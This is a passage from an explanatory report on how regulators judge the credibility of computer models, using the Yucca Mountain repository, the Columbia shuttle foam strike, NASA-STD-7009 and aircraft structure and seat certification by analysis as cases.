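DOE applied for a licence in 2008. Its prediction came from a performance assessment, a chain of computer models in which each model's output becomes the next one's input.

The chain starts with infiltration, the share of rain and snow that soaks down past the plant roots. A flow model tracks this water through the fractured rock and estimates how much drips into the tunnels. Corrosion models predict when the titanium shields and the nickel-alloy packages will develop holes. Other models calculate how fast the exposed waste dissolves, how it travels down to the water table, and how groundwater carries it south towards the farms of Amargosa Valley. Some elements stick to minerals on the way and arrive much later than the water. A final model converts contamination in well water into a dose.

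Part of that last step can be done by hand, because the regulations fix the numbers. DOE must assume that the year's contamination mixes into 3,000 acre-feet of well water, about 3.7 billion litres, and that a person drinks 2 litres a day, or 730 litres a year. That person swallows about one five-millionth of the year's contamination. Food grown with the same water adds to the dose.

DOE treated epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separately. For poorly known quantities such as corrosion rates and rock properties, it drew 300 sets of values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into 300 equally likely slices and uses every slice once. Earthquakes and volcanic eruptions happen at random times, so for each set of values DOE averaged the dose over many possible histories of such events. The mean dose in year t is then

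D̄(t) = (1/300) Σ D(t | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the i-th set of values and D(t | eᵢ) is the dose in year t averaged over the random events. As with the 59 runs of a reactor code, this sampling covers only processes that the models include.

### What DOE had to show

The NRC wrote a separate set of rules for this one site, 10 CFR Part 63. Congress had told the agency to match standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set for Yucca Mountain, according to NRC's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001). eCFR's *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards* lists the current limits. They apply to a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater and has the same diet as today's Amargosa Valley residents. That person may receive at most 15 millirem (mrem) a year for the first 10,000 years, and at most 100 mrem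 a year from then until a million years. An average American receives roughly 300 mrem a year from natural sources.

DOE must show a "reasonable expectation" that doses will stay within these limits. This standard requires less than absolute proof, which the rule describes as impossible over such periods. DOE may not leave out an important parameter just because it is hard to quantify, and it must consider the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes.

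The rule removes some uncertainties by specifying what DOE must or may assume. DOE must assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when it applied for a license, so it doesn't have to forecast what the people of Amargosa Valley will eat in half a million years. It may ignore any event with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a year, even though such an event could have up to a 1% chance of happening over a million years. After 10,000 years, DOE may represent the climate by a constant flow of water through the rock, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 41 mm a year and cut off at 10 and 100 mm. The predicted dose is therefore conditional on these assumptions.

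Compliance depends on the mean dose. For reactors, the NRC wants 95% confidence that the temperature stays below its limit, and an analyst who makes an uncertain range too wide usually raises the bound. But too wide a range can lower a mean, which analysts call risk dilution. Suppose a leak will give people 200 mrem a year for 10,000 years, but nobody knows when it will start. If it is equally likely to start at any time in a period of 100,000 years, the mean dose in a typical year is 20 mrem. If the analysts know less and spread the start over a million years, the mean falls to 2 mrem. The mean complies in both cases, even though every run breaks the 100 mrem limit. Reviewers of a repository therefore have to look for ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow.

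### Ten thousand years or a million

EPA's original standard, issued in 2001, covered only the first 10,000 years. Congress had required the standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, but the Academy's 1995 study had found no scientific basis for a 10,000-year limit. The highest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and the Academy recommended that the standard cover the time of greatest risk. It thought analysts could assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository for about a million years, as long as the geology stayed stable.

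EPA doubted that projections for so distant a time were reliable enough to regulate by, even though the models could produce them. It also thought that the Academy had not fully considered long-term changes in climate and human behaviour. DOE called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

Nevada sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because it contradicted the Academy's advice. The statute required EPA to follow that advice, so the judges did not need to decide whether anyone could predict doses over a million years. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the 15 mrem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit almost seven times higher for the period after that, when predictions are least certain. The NRC adopted both limits in 2009.

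### The staff's findings and the state of the project

DOE predicted that the mean dose would peak at about 0.24 mrem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 mrem a year over one million years, roughly 1/60 and 1/50 of the respective limits. In October 2014 the NRC staff published the volume of their safety evaluation that covers the repository after closure. They concluded that DOE had met the Part 63 requirements for that period, including the dose limits and multiple barriers.

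The staff published the last volumes in January 2015 and advised against authorising construction for the time being. DOE did not yet hold the necessary land and water rights, and its environmental impact statement needed a supplement, but neither objection concerned the dose prediction.

By then the project had lost its political support. DOE had tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the NRC had suspended its review in 2011. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume the review while it still had money to do so, and the staff then finished their evaluation. The hearing in which Nevada was to challenge the models has not resumed, so the staff's conclusion has never been tested in cross-examination, and the commissioners have not ruled on it.

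Federal law still designates Yucca Mountain as the repository site, but the repository has no construction authorisation and no opening date, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*. In July 2026 DOE announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which may host nuclear fuel facilities that include waste disposal. The Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reports that a DOE spokesperson said Congress would probably have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site. In August, Nevada's senators reintroduced a bill to rule the site out permanently. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes the bill as in line with the White House's plans.

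### The argument that such models cannot be validated

Scientists had questioned this use of models long before DOE applied. The best-known critique is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by two earth scientists and a philosopher, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz. They use "verify" in its dictionary sense of establishing that something is true, which is much stronger than ASME's sense of checking that a program solves its equations.

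They begin from the premise that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the result. Arithmetic is closed, but a groundwater model is open because its inputs include the permeability of the rock everywhere. Hydrologists measure permeability in only a few places, often on samples far smaller than the model's blocks of rock, and measuring it everywhere would mean mining out the region. Even the measurements depend on assumptions, for example that minerals and water have reached chemical equilibrium.

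It follows that a failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what. A successful prediction creates a different difficulty, which the authors call non-uniqueness: models with different contents can fit the same data. A simple aquifer shows how this happens. Rain seeps into a layer of rock at a rate R, and the water flows sideways from a ridge at x = 0 to a river at x = L. The transmissivity T measures how easily the layer lets water through. The water level above the river is

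h(x) = R(L² − x²) / 2T

The water levels in the wells depend only on the ratio of recharge to transmissivity, R/T. If a modeller raises both quantities tenfold, the model fits the measured levels equally well, but ten times as much water flows through the rock, so contamination reaches the river in a tenth of the time. The well levels therefore can't show which model gives the right travel time, which is the quantity that matters for safety. Similarly, two neural networks can score alike in testing and behave differently in use.

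A pumping test that measured T directly would distinguish between these two models. Other kinds of data can therefore reduce non-uniqueness, but Oreskes and colleagues reply that modellers never have such data for every part of a real site. Errors in different parts of a model can also cancel each other out, often without anyone being able to tell.

Their last premise is that observing what a model predicts does not prove the model right. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Agreement with observations can make a model more probable, especially if the observations are numerous and varied, and they call this confirmation. They conclude that confirmation is always partial, that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, and that such models are mainly useful for guiding further research.

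The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) had reached a similar conclusion from practice. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* treats a model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove. It uses three cases (an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California) to show that calibration does not lead to a unique model. Konikow and Bredehoeft still recommend testing, because studying a model's errors improves it, but they would drop the words "validation" and "verification" from their field.

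The argument from logic applies to all science, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. It counts against a reactor code as much as against a repository model, so a regulator can't use it to accept one and reject the other. Their evidence about past forecasts is more useful here. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee. Five studies is a small sample, but the forecasts covered years or decades, and the Yucca Mountain prediction covers a million years.

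Adding detail to the models may not help. In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox". Each process that modellers add makes a model more realistic but also brings new parameters and assumptions, which make it harder to know whether a test of the whole model means anything. DOE's assessment had hundreds of uncertain inputs.

### Adequate for a stated use

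Engineers reply that a model can be false in many details and still be accurate enough for a stated use, and that validating a model never meant claiming it was true. Davis and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories took this view of Yucca Mountain in 1991. They held that a model needs only to be adequate for a given purpose, here compliance with federal regulations, and that validation is a process of building confidence. Oreskes and colleagues discuss their account.

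This answers the argument from logic. Oreskes and colleagues object that the definition assumes the regulations are adequate, and they ask who decides what is acceptable. That is a fair question, but it also applies to the 2,200 °F limit in reactors. A regulator can answer it by fixing the limit before anyone sees the model's results.

Nuclear agencies also weakened the engineers' case by claiming more than adequacy. DOE's 1986 definition required a model to reflect "the behavior of the real world". In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote of a "good" representation of the actual processes, and in 2007 of an "adequate" one. Nordstrom (2012), a geochemist at the US Geological Survey, treats this change as a reason to abandon the word "validation" in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, although the change also brings the definition closer to what engineers can defend.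 Nordstrom also sees a problem with incentives, because the agencies paid consultants to validate their models, and a consultant with a large contract is unlikely to report that the task is impossible.

Measurement is a more serious problem for the engineers' reply. To say that a model is accurate enough, engineers have to estimate its error, and in V&V 20 that estimate starts from E = S − D, the simulated value minus the measured value. At Yucca Mountain, S is the predicted dose, and there is no measured dose to use as D. The application domain lies almost entirely outside the validation domain, so the engineers can measure the accuracy of parts of the chain of models but not of its final result.

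In its laboratory corrosion tests, DOE exposed samples of the nickel alloy to hot, salty water for about five years, and the samples lost on the order of 10 nanometres a year. At that rate, the outer shell of a waste package, which is about 25 mm thick, would last some 2.5 million years. Applying the rate to the million-year regulatory period extends the test result by a factor of about 200,000, which is valid only if no faster form of corrosion sets in later. DOE modelled several faster forms, including cracks and localised attack, but it could include only those that its experts had identified.

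The large margin protects against errors in the size of known effects. If the predicted dose is 60 times below the limit, the model can be wrong by a factor of 10 and still be adequate. But the margin is calculated with the same models, so it may not cover a process they omit. If such a process opened most of the packages early, it could raise the dose by much more than the corrosion tests would suggest.

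DOE's own specialists seem to have accepted part of the criticism. Nordstrom recalls a meeting in Denver in July 1994, of which he knows no official summary. Participants generally agreed that nobody could validate the models in the total assessment, though many thought small laboratory-scale models could be partially validated. They preferred to speak of "confidence-building". He also reports a common rule of thumb that a groundwater model should forecast no further ahead than the length of the record it has matched. No repository could meet that rule, so a regulator who adopted it would have to refuse every licence or find other grounds for a decision.

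### Evidence in place of a test

At Yucca Mountain, the evidence was of several kinds, all partial. Besides the corrosion tests, DOE heated the rock around an underground tunnel for four years and compared the measured temperatures with predictions. This tested the models of heat and moisture at the scale of a real tunnel, but for a much shorter time than the centuries the repository would stay hot.

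Natural analogues cover longer periods than any laboratory experiment can. At Peña Blanca in northern Mexico, a uranium deposit lies in volcanic rock above the water table, in a dry climate like Nevada's. Geologists can measure how far the uranium has moved since water first reached it, but they have to infer how much uranium was there at the start and how much water has flowed through since. Different combinations of those two estimates could fit the same measurements, as in the aquifer where R and T could rise together. Peña Blanca also has no nickel-alloy packages, and much of the repository's predicted safety depends on them.

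The NRC staff checked DOE's results with their own performance assessment code, which they had developed with a contractor in Texas. They also used it to find out which assumptions mattered most. A second model can expose programming mistakes and doubtful choices, as the disagreements among the BEMUSE teams did. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when both use the same site data and the same ideas about how water moves through the mountain, because both can then contain the same error.

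The remaining argument rests on multiple barriers. If the packages and the rock each cut the release by 90%, and they fail for unrelated reasons, one can fail completely and the other will still hold back 90%. This argument requires less precision than the dose calculation and offers some protection against a mistake in any single model. Section 63.101 of the rules, reproduced by FindLaw, lets the commissioners add such qualitative judgements to the numbers and treat the diversity of the barriers as a sign of resilience. However, the barriers at Yucca Mountain are not fully independent, since more water in the rock could both speed up corrosion and carry the waste away faster. The commissioners will not have to decide how much weight to give the barriers' diversity unless the licensing hearing resumes.

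## The foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam about 20 inches long broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at NASA and its contractors saw the strike on film the next day. Over the following week they used computer models to judge whether the shuttle could return safely, and they concluded that it could. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

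Fragile tiles protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry, and panels of a harder material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), protected the front edges of its wings. The film did not show exactly where the foam had hit, so the engineers had to consider damage to both.

### The Crater formula

For the tiles, Boeing's engineers used a program called Crater. It began in 1966 as an equation for damage by micrometeoroids, and engineers adapted it between 1979 and 1985 to predict how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the formula:

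p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_P^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, ρ_P is its density, and V is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

Crater is an empirical formula, which engineers calibrated with tests in which foam, ice and metal struck tiles. No test projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, a little more than a golf ball, and each hit a single tile rather than a group of tiles like those on the shuttle. The engineers had not tested larger projectiles because they did not believe debris that large could hit the shuttle. Before 2003 they mainly used Crater on launch days to decide whether ice on the fuel tank was dangerous.

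| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within Crater's validation domain, but its size was far outside it. Its volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. The team believed at the time that the factor was 640, which matches the larger of its two initial size estimates, 20 × 16 × 6 inches.

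In the formula, the depth of the hole is proportional to the projectile's diameter for projectiles of the same shape. The largest test block was 1 inch wide and 3 inches long. A block 6 inches wide and 20 inches long should therefore make a hole about six times as deep if it hits the same tile at the same speed. No test had shown whether this holds for foam large enough to hit several tiles at once.

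### A prediction the engineers discounted

A Boeing engineer in Houston ran Crater over the weekend after the launch. He had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater to Houston from its office in Huntington Beach, California, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers there.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which could let hot gas reach the aluminium underneath and burn through it during re-entry. The team discounted the prediction partly because Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in the calibration tests. Boeing's report to NASA called the program "designed to be conservative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. The formula also left out the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the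 rest, and the team assumed that the foam had stopped at that layer.

The dense layer existed, but the team had no test or theory showing that it would stop a piece of foam this large. The calibration tests showed that Crater overpredicts damage from small projectiles, but a model's error can change direction with size, as it did for the reactor code TRAC in the bypass tests. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Crater is conservative within its validated limits and its precision is unknown outside them.

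The accident did not settle whether Crater was right about the tiles, because the fatal damage was to the leading edge of the wing.

### The leading edge

For the RCC panels, the team used a separate formula similar to Crater. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. They had intended it to help designers choose the panels' thickness, not to assess damage during a flight.

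According to this formula, debris would penetrate the RCC at impact angles above 15 degrees. Another group of analysts worked out 15 possible impacts from the likely paths of the foam. Only one was on the leading edge, at an angle of 21 degrees, so the formula predicted a hole in that case. The team argued that foam, because it is less dense than ice, would not penetrate the RCC at angles up to 21 degrees. This conclusion relied on judgement, and some of the engineers were uncomfortable with it.

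The argument left out the foam's size. The foam was about 24 times less dense than ice, but it had roughly 530 times the volume of the test cylinders, so it weighed about 22 times as much (1.67 pounds against 0.075). Its low density would have spread the impact over a larger area, but the team had no data to show whether this mattered more than the extra weight.

The team did no further analysis of the RCC. Board member Sally Ride told reporters there had been very little discussion of it, according to a transcript published by SpaceRef.

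### What the managers heard

The engineers knew their results were uncertain and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped the effort to get them from the military after the managers she asked said they knew of no formal requirement for them. The engineers then had to use their analysis to show they needed the images, but the analysis was unreliable without them.

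At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, the manager of the engineering support room. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than any in its database. They still concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to safety.

An hour later, McCormack summarised the analysis for Ham's team without the engineers' slides. He described Crater as the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about its inputs (the foam's size, its angle and where it had hit). In the transcript, he does not mention that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's tests, or that the engineers had set aside the depth of damage it predicted. He said briefly that they saw no problem if the foam had hit the RCC.

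Ham asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant that NASA would only have to replace some tiles after landing, and McCormack said it did. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the official minutes contained nothing about the foam. Mission control had already told the crew that there was no cause for concern.

Ham had also said earlier in the week that little could be done during the flight about any damage. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA study a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis and a repair in orbit. The Board thinks such a plan might have saved the crew, so a clearer warning could have been useful.

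### The impact test

In the summer of 2003, investigators tested the wing's leading edge at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio. They first fired foam at panel 6, taken from the shuttle Discovery, and produced a 3-inch crack. On 7 July they fired a 1.67-pound piece at panel 8 at 777 feet per second (237 m/s), making a hole 16 inches across. The aviation journalist Warwick reports that the damage surprised the testers and that Board member Scott Hubbard said the test had established the "direct cause" of the accident.

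The test showed that such a strike could make a large hole, but not that the strike on 16 January did. Investigators also had the wreckage, which had led them to focus on the left wing's RCC panels. The Board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge, and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for assessing debris damage to the heat shield. Spaceflight Now reproduces both findings.

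Under the shuttle's original specification, the heat shield had to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, because the designers assumed only tiny pieces of debris would hit it. The foam in the July test hit with roughly 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, about 2.6 million times as much. The Board found that the panels were much tougher than the specification required. The managers therefore had some basis for their confidence in the panels, but it went far beyond the evidence from small pieces of ice.

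More general computer codes, which calculate how materials deform and break, could have handled a larger projectile in January 2003. Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because checking them against tests would have taken time. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Form Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing Leading Edge RCC Panel 8* describes how investigators applied one such code, LS-DYNA, to the RCC panels after the accident and compared its results with the panel 8 test.

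### Three separate failures

Using Crater outside its validation domain was the hardest of the failures to avoid, because Crater was the approved tool and the shuttle was already in orbit. Engineers who assess reactors and scaffolds also extrapolate, but they have a reason to think the model should still apply, such as matching dimensionless groups or separate tests of each joint. The Columbia team had no such reason for large pieces of foam.

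The team also believed that it could safely discount the prediction because the tool was known to overpredict. A conservative tool protects people only if they act on its predictions. Engineers who correct for the overprediction need to know how large it is. In the terms of V&V 20, the team needed the comparison error E for a piece of foam this size, and it had E only for small projectiles. Discounting the prediction would have been a mistake even if everyone at NASA had known that the team was extrapolating.

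Finally, the managers who had to decide never received an adequate statement of the uncertainty. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board holds that the engineers should have presented a quantified range and that the managers should have demanded one. The engineers might not have been able to calculate a trustworthy range, since they had no data for foam of that size. But they could have told the managers that the approved tool predicted a hole through the tile, and that their main reason for doubting it came from tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam. That would have been a strong argument for getting the photographs.

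### NASA's standard for models and simulations

In 2005, as part of its response to the accident, NASA began work on NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations. It released an interim version in 2006 and the first full edition in 2008. The latest revision, 7009B, is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). An accompanying handbook from NASA (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

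The standard lists credibility factors, each rated from 0 to 4. For validation, level 0 means insufficient evidence. Level 4 means that all of the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operation, according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*. A project sets a target level for each factor, scores the model on the same scale and compares the two. How much evidence the project needs depends on the risk of relying on the model. US regulators take the same approach with medical devices.

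Santandrea and colleagues explain that the 2024 revision separates two assessments. One covers the model's development, including verification, validation and the quality of the data behind it. The other covers a particular use of the model, including how closely that use resembles earlier ones and how well the analysts have characterised the uncertainty. Both include technical review and the management of models and data.

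Nobody has officially scored the Columbia analysis, but the Board's account suggests how it would have fared on some of the factors.

| Factor | Question for the assessor | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | How similar is this use to past ones? | First use of Crater during a mission, on a far larger object than usual |
| Validation | How well do results agree with reference data? | Conservative in tests up to 3 cubic inches, with no data above that |
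| Uncertainty characterisation | Have analysts quantified uncertainty in the inputs and its effect on the result? | Several foam sizes and impact points, but no quantified range |
| Technical review | Has anyone independent reviewed the work? | No review by the experienced Crater engineers in California |

A model could do well on validation for small debris and still do badly on use assessment for a large piece of foam. Assessing the two separately makes a poor result on the second harder to overlook.

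The standard also addresses the loss of caveats before they reach managers. The 2008 edition required analysts who had used a model outside its limits of operation to warn decision-makers explicitly in their reports, and to estimate, at least qualitatively, how much this mattered. Under that rule, the Columbia team would have had to report that the size of the foam was outside Crater's limits.

Some of the requirements concern only disclosure. NASA's software engineering handbook says that six in an earlier edition begin with "Shall document" and require nothing beyond documentation. Analysts who had done no validation had to say so clearly. Such a rule gives a manager a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't require analysts to produce it.

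NASA-STD-7009 is an internal standard, not a regulator's rule. Each NASA programme or project defines its own acceptance criteria, which the agency's delegated Technical Authority then approves. Reactor owners, by contrast, have to convince the NRC, which does not run any power plants. Ham's position shows why independence matters. She was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it had found the foam was a serious danger.

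A credibility score can show what kinds of evidence a model lacks and how far it falls short of the project's targets, but not how wrong a prediction may be. The software company ESRD describes the charts of these scores as ordinal assessments of process maturity. On an ordinal scale, a 3 is better than a 2 by an unspecified amount, so an average of the scores has no clear meaning. High scores for review and data management would not have made up for the lack of impact tests with large pieces of foam. To find out how deep the hole was, an engineer would still have needed those tests or a photograph of the wing.

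## Aircraft structures and seats certified by analysis

NASA wrote its modelling standard for its own projects, but an airliner manufacturer has to satisfy an outside regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.307), the manufacturer must show that the structure is strong enough under every critical load. It may use analysis only for the kinds of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable", as quoted in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, and must run tests for the rest. The rule for large helicopters, in eCFR's *Proof of structure*, is almost identical.

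The rule legally requires the application domain to be close to the validation domain. Under such a rule, the Columbia engineers could not have relied on Crater for such a large piece of foam. But the rule defines the domain by resemblance to earlier structures, not by numerical ranges. It doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be, so the FAA's guidance has to do that.

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) states that the basic intent of the rule has not changed since the early 1940s. Engineers now mostly use the finite element method, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. The FAA accepts standard formulas for simple structures with a clear load path. It considers finite element models of complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

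The structure must carry the limit load, which is the highest load the manufacturer expects in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, without failing.

### From strips of material to a whole airframe

A test to ultimate load often bends the structure permanently, so testing every critical load would take too many airframes. Much of the evidence is therefore analysis, even for an entirely new aircraft. Engineers build confidence in the analysis through a series of tests called the test pyramid.

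The bottom level of the test pyramid consists of coupons, small samples of material that engineers load until they break. The levels above are, in order, structural elements, details such as joints, subcomponents such as a wing panel, and components such as a complete wing. Specimens become more complex and fewer towards the top. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), draft memorandum CM-S-014 from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends comparing tests with calculations at every level, so that engineers can isolate an error before it becomes hard to find in a larger model. The lower levels serve the same purpose as the separate-effects tests of a reactor code. But the top level can be a full-size aircraft, so engineers don't have to scale up results from a small facility.

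For the largest tests, the manufacturer has to choose which loads to apply. It may combine several load cases in one test, each critical for a different part of the structure. Analysis covers the untested load cases. If the manufacturer used a model to pick the critical cases, EASA wants the test results to confirm the choice.

EASA also wants analysts to finish their calculations before they see the test results. It describes agreement within 5% for deformations and 10% for strains (how much the material stretches relative to its length) as commonly accepted, though not as a fixed limit.

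Reactor analysts have to quantify the uncertainty of a realistic calculation, but aircraft manufacturers seldom do so formally. EASA reports that probabilistic methods are still used mostly in research. The industry relies instead on safety factors, conservative assumptions and checks on the most important inputs. The safety factor of 1.5 comes from experience, not from a calculated probability of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a wing is to break.

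### How much testing a new design needs

The FAA's guidance has applicants put each structure in one of three classes, which helps to determine how much new testing they need.

| Class | Relation to structures already tested | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design or materials, or behaviour that earlier tests don't allow analysts to predict adequately | Analysis, with new tests to limit and ultimate load |
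| Similar new | Similar or comparable design and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited new tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis validated by earlier tests |

If a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to carry the extra load, the FAA may accept the original tests as sufficient validation, provided the materials and general layout stay the same. If the manufacturer changes the spacing of the wing's ribs and has to rework the finite element model extensively, it may need more tests. In a clearer case of extrapolation, EASA says a model validated for bird strikes on metal structures can't be used for composite ones without additional validation.

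An applicant has to justify any class other than "new" by showing how accurate its methods are and how closely the structure resembles one that has been tested. The comparison covers loads, stresses, materials and deflections, and how far the analysis extrapolates beyond the stresses reached in tests. EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026), notes for a presentation to specialists, recommends the same principles for aeroelasticity, the study of how air loads and flexible structures affect each other.

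The classification still depends on judgement, and EASA admits that it can lead to long discussions with applicants, who save money if they can avoid a test. Agreeing on a threshold can make the decision less arbitrary. For example, the applicant might have to run a test whenever the predicted strain exceeds 80% of the maximum allowed. EASA also warns that small changes can accumulate until the latest version of a wing is well outside the conditions of the original tests, even if each version is nearly identical to the one before it.

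### The A380 wing

In February 2006 Airbus tested the first completed set of wings for its A380 airliner. The wings carried the limit load successfully, as AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports, and Airbus then increased the load towards 1.5 times that value. One wing ruptured between its two engines before reaching the target. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* puts the failure at 1.45 times the limit load, by which point the wing had bent by more than 24 feet. Aviation Week's *Other News* (2006) reports that it broke as the load was rising from 1.45 to 1.5. The shortfall was therefore at most

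(1.50 − 1.45) / 1.50 = 3.3%

Airbus's analysis must have predicted failure at 1.5 times the limit load or higher, since otherwise it would not have shown that the design complied. If it predicted exactly 1.5 and the wing broke at 1.45, the model overestimated the strength by 3.4%. That is a small error for structural modelling. It would fall within the 5% that EASA describes as acceptable for deformations, although it is harder to predict when a structure will break than how far it will bend.

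A model can thus be accurate by ordinary standards and still give the wrong result on compliance if the design has almost no margin. To allow for a 5% overestimate, Airbus would have needed a predicted failure load of 1.5 × 1.05, or about 1.58 times the limit load. That extra strength adds weight, which increases fuel use on every flight. The wing that broke was still much stronger than normal service should require, but a manufacturer has to meet the full factor of 1.5.

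Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority owner EADS, ruled out a second test the following month. According to Flight International, he said the company had enough evidence "to prove that the wing is good" and might add minor local reinforcement. Airbus then strengthened the wing, adding about 30 kg, and the European and US authorities certified the aircraft in December 2006. Without a second test, the evidence for the strengthened wing had to come from analysis corrected using the results of the first test.

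The FAA's later guidance allows for this. After a failure below ultimate load, the applicant must investigate the cause. Whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the failed test can still validate the analysis. The A380 was a favourable case, because the strengthened wing closely resembled the tested one and the analysis had to extend only from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit load. But once Airbus had used the test to correct its model, the test could no longer serve as an independent check.

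### Crash tests for seats

The FAA's guidance on seats gives more exact numbers that a simulation must meet. According to the Federal Register, a 1988 rule added a dynamic crash standard of 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity, to an older static standard of 9 g. In the dynamic test, engineers strap a dummy weighing about 170 pounds (77 kg) into the seat, mount the seat on a sled and decelerate it suddenly. The curve of deceleration over time is called the crash pulse.

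Section 25.562 requires two such tests. In one, which represents a mainly vertical impact, the speed must change by at least 35 feet per second and the deceleration must reach 14 g within 0.08 seconds. In the other, a mainly forward impact, the speed must change by at least 44 feet per second (13.4 m/s) and the deceleration must reach 16 g within 0.09 seconds. The change in speed is the area under the pulse. For a pulse that rises and falls in straight lines, with peak a and duration T, that area is

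Δv = ½ a T

With a = 16 g, or 515 feet per second squared, and Δv = 44 feet per second, the pulse lasts 0.17 seconds. It peaks after 0.085 seconds, just inside the permitted time.

To pass, the seat must stay attached to the floor and the dummy's readings must stay within certain limits. The compressive load on its lower spine, called the lumbar load, may not exceed 1,500 pounds. Where the head can strike something, the head injury criterion (HIC) may not exceed 1,000. It is

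HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head in g, the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and the analyst chooses the interval that gives the highest value. An average of 60 g for 0.036 seconds gives an HIC of about 1,000. Slowing the head by the same amount over twice the time, at an average of 30 g, gives only about 355. The power of 2.5 also magnifies simulation errors, so a model that underestimates the head's acceleration by 4% will underestimate the HIC by about 10%.

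When the FAA proposed dynamic seat tests for small aircraft in 1986, it thought there was too little data to accept calculations instead, but it worded the rule so that it could accept them later. In 2003 it published guidance on simulation, Advisory Circular 20-146. It later replaced this with a revised version, 20-146A, described in the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), and issued an amended text in November 2024. The circular sets out one acceptable method, and applicants may propose others.

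The circular specifies that the "occupant" in the model is the test dummy, not a human, so the applicant has to predict only what the dummy's instruments would record. The assumption that those readings are a reasonable guide to injury is part of the regulation.

### Agreement with a tested seat

An applicant must show by physical tests that a baseline seat meets the requirements. It then simulates the same tests and compares the results. Before comparing them, it must refine the mesh and time steps to check that numerical errors are small relative to the differences the FAA will allow between simulation and test.

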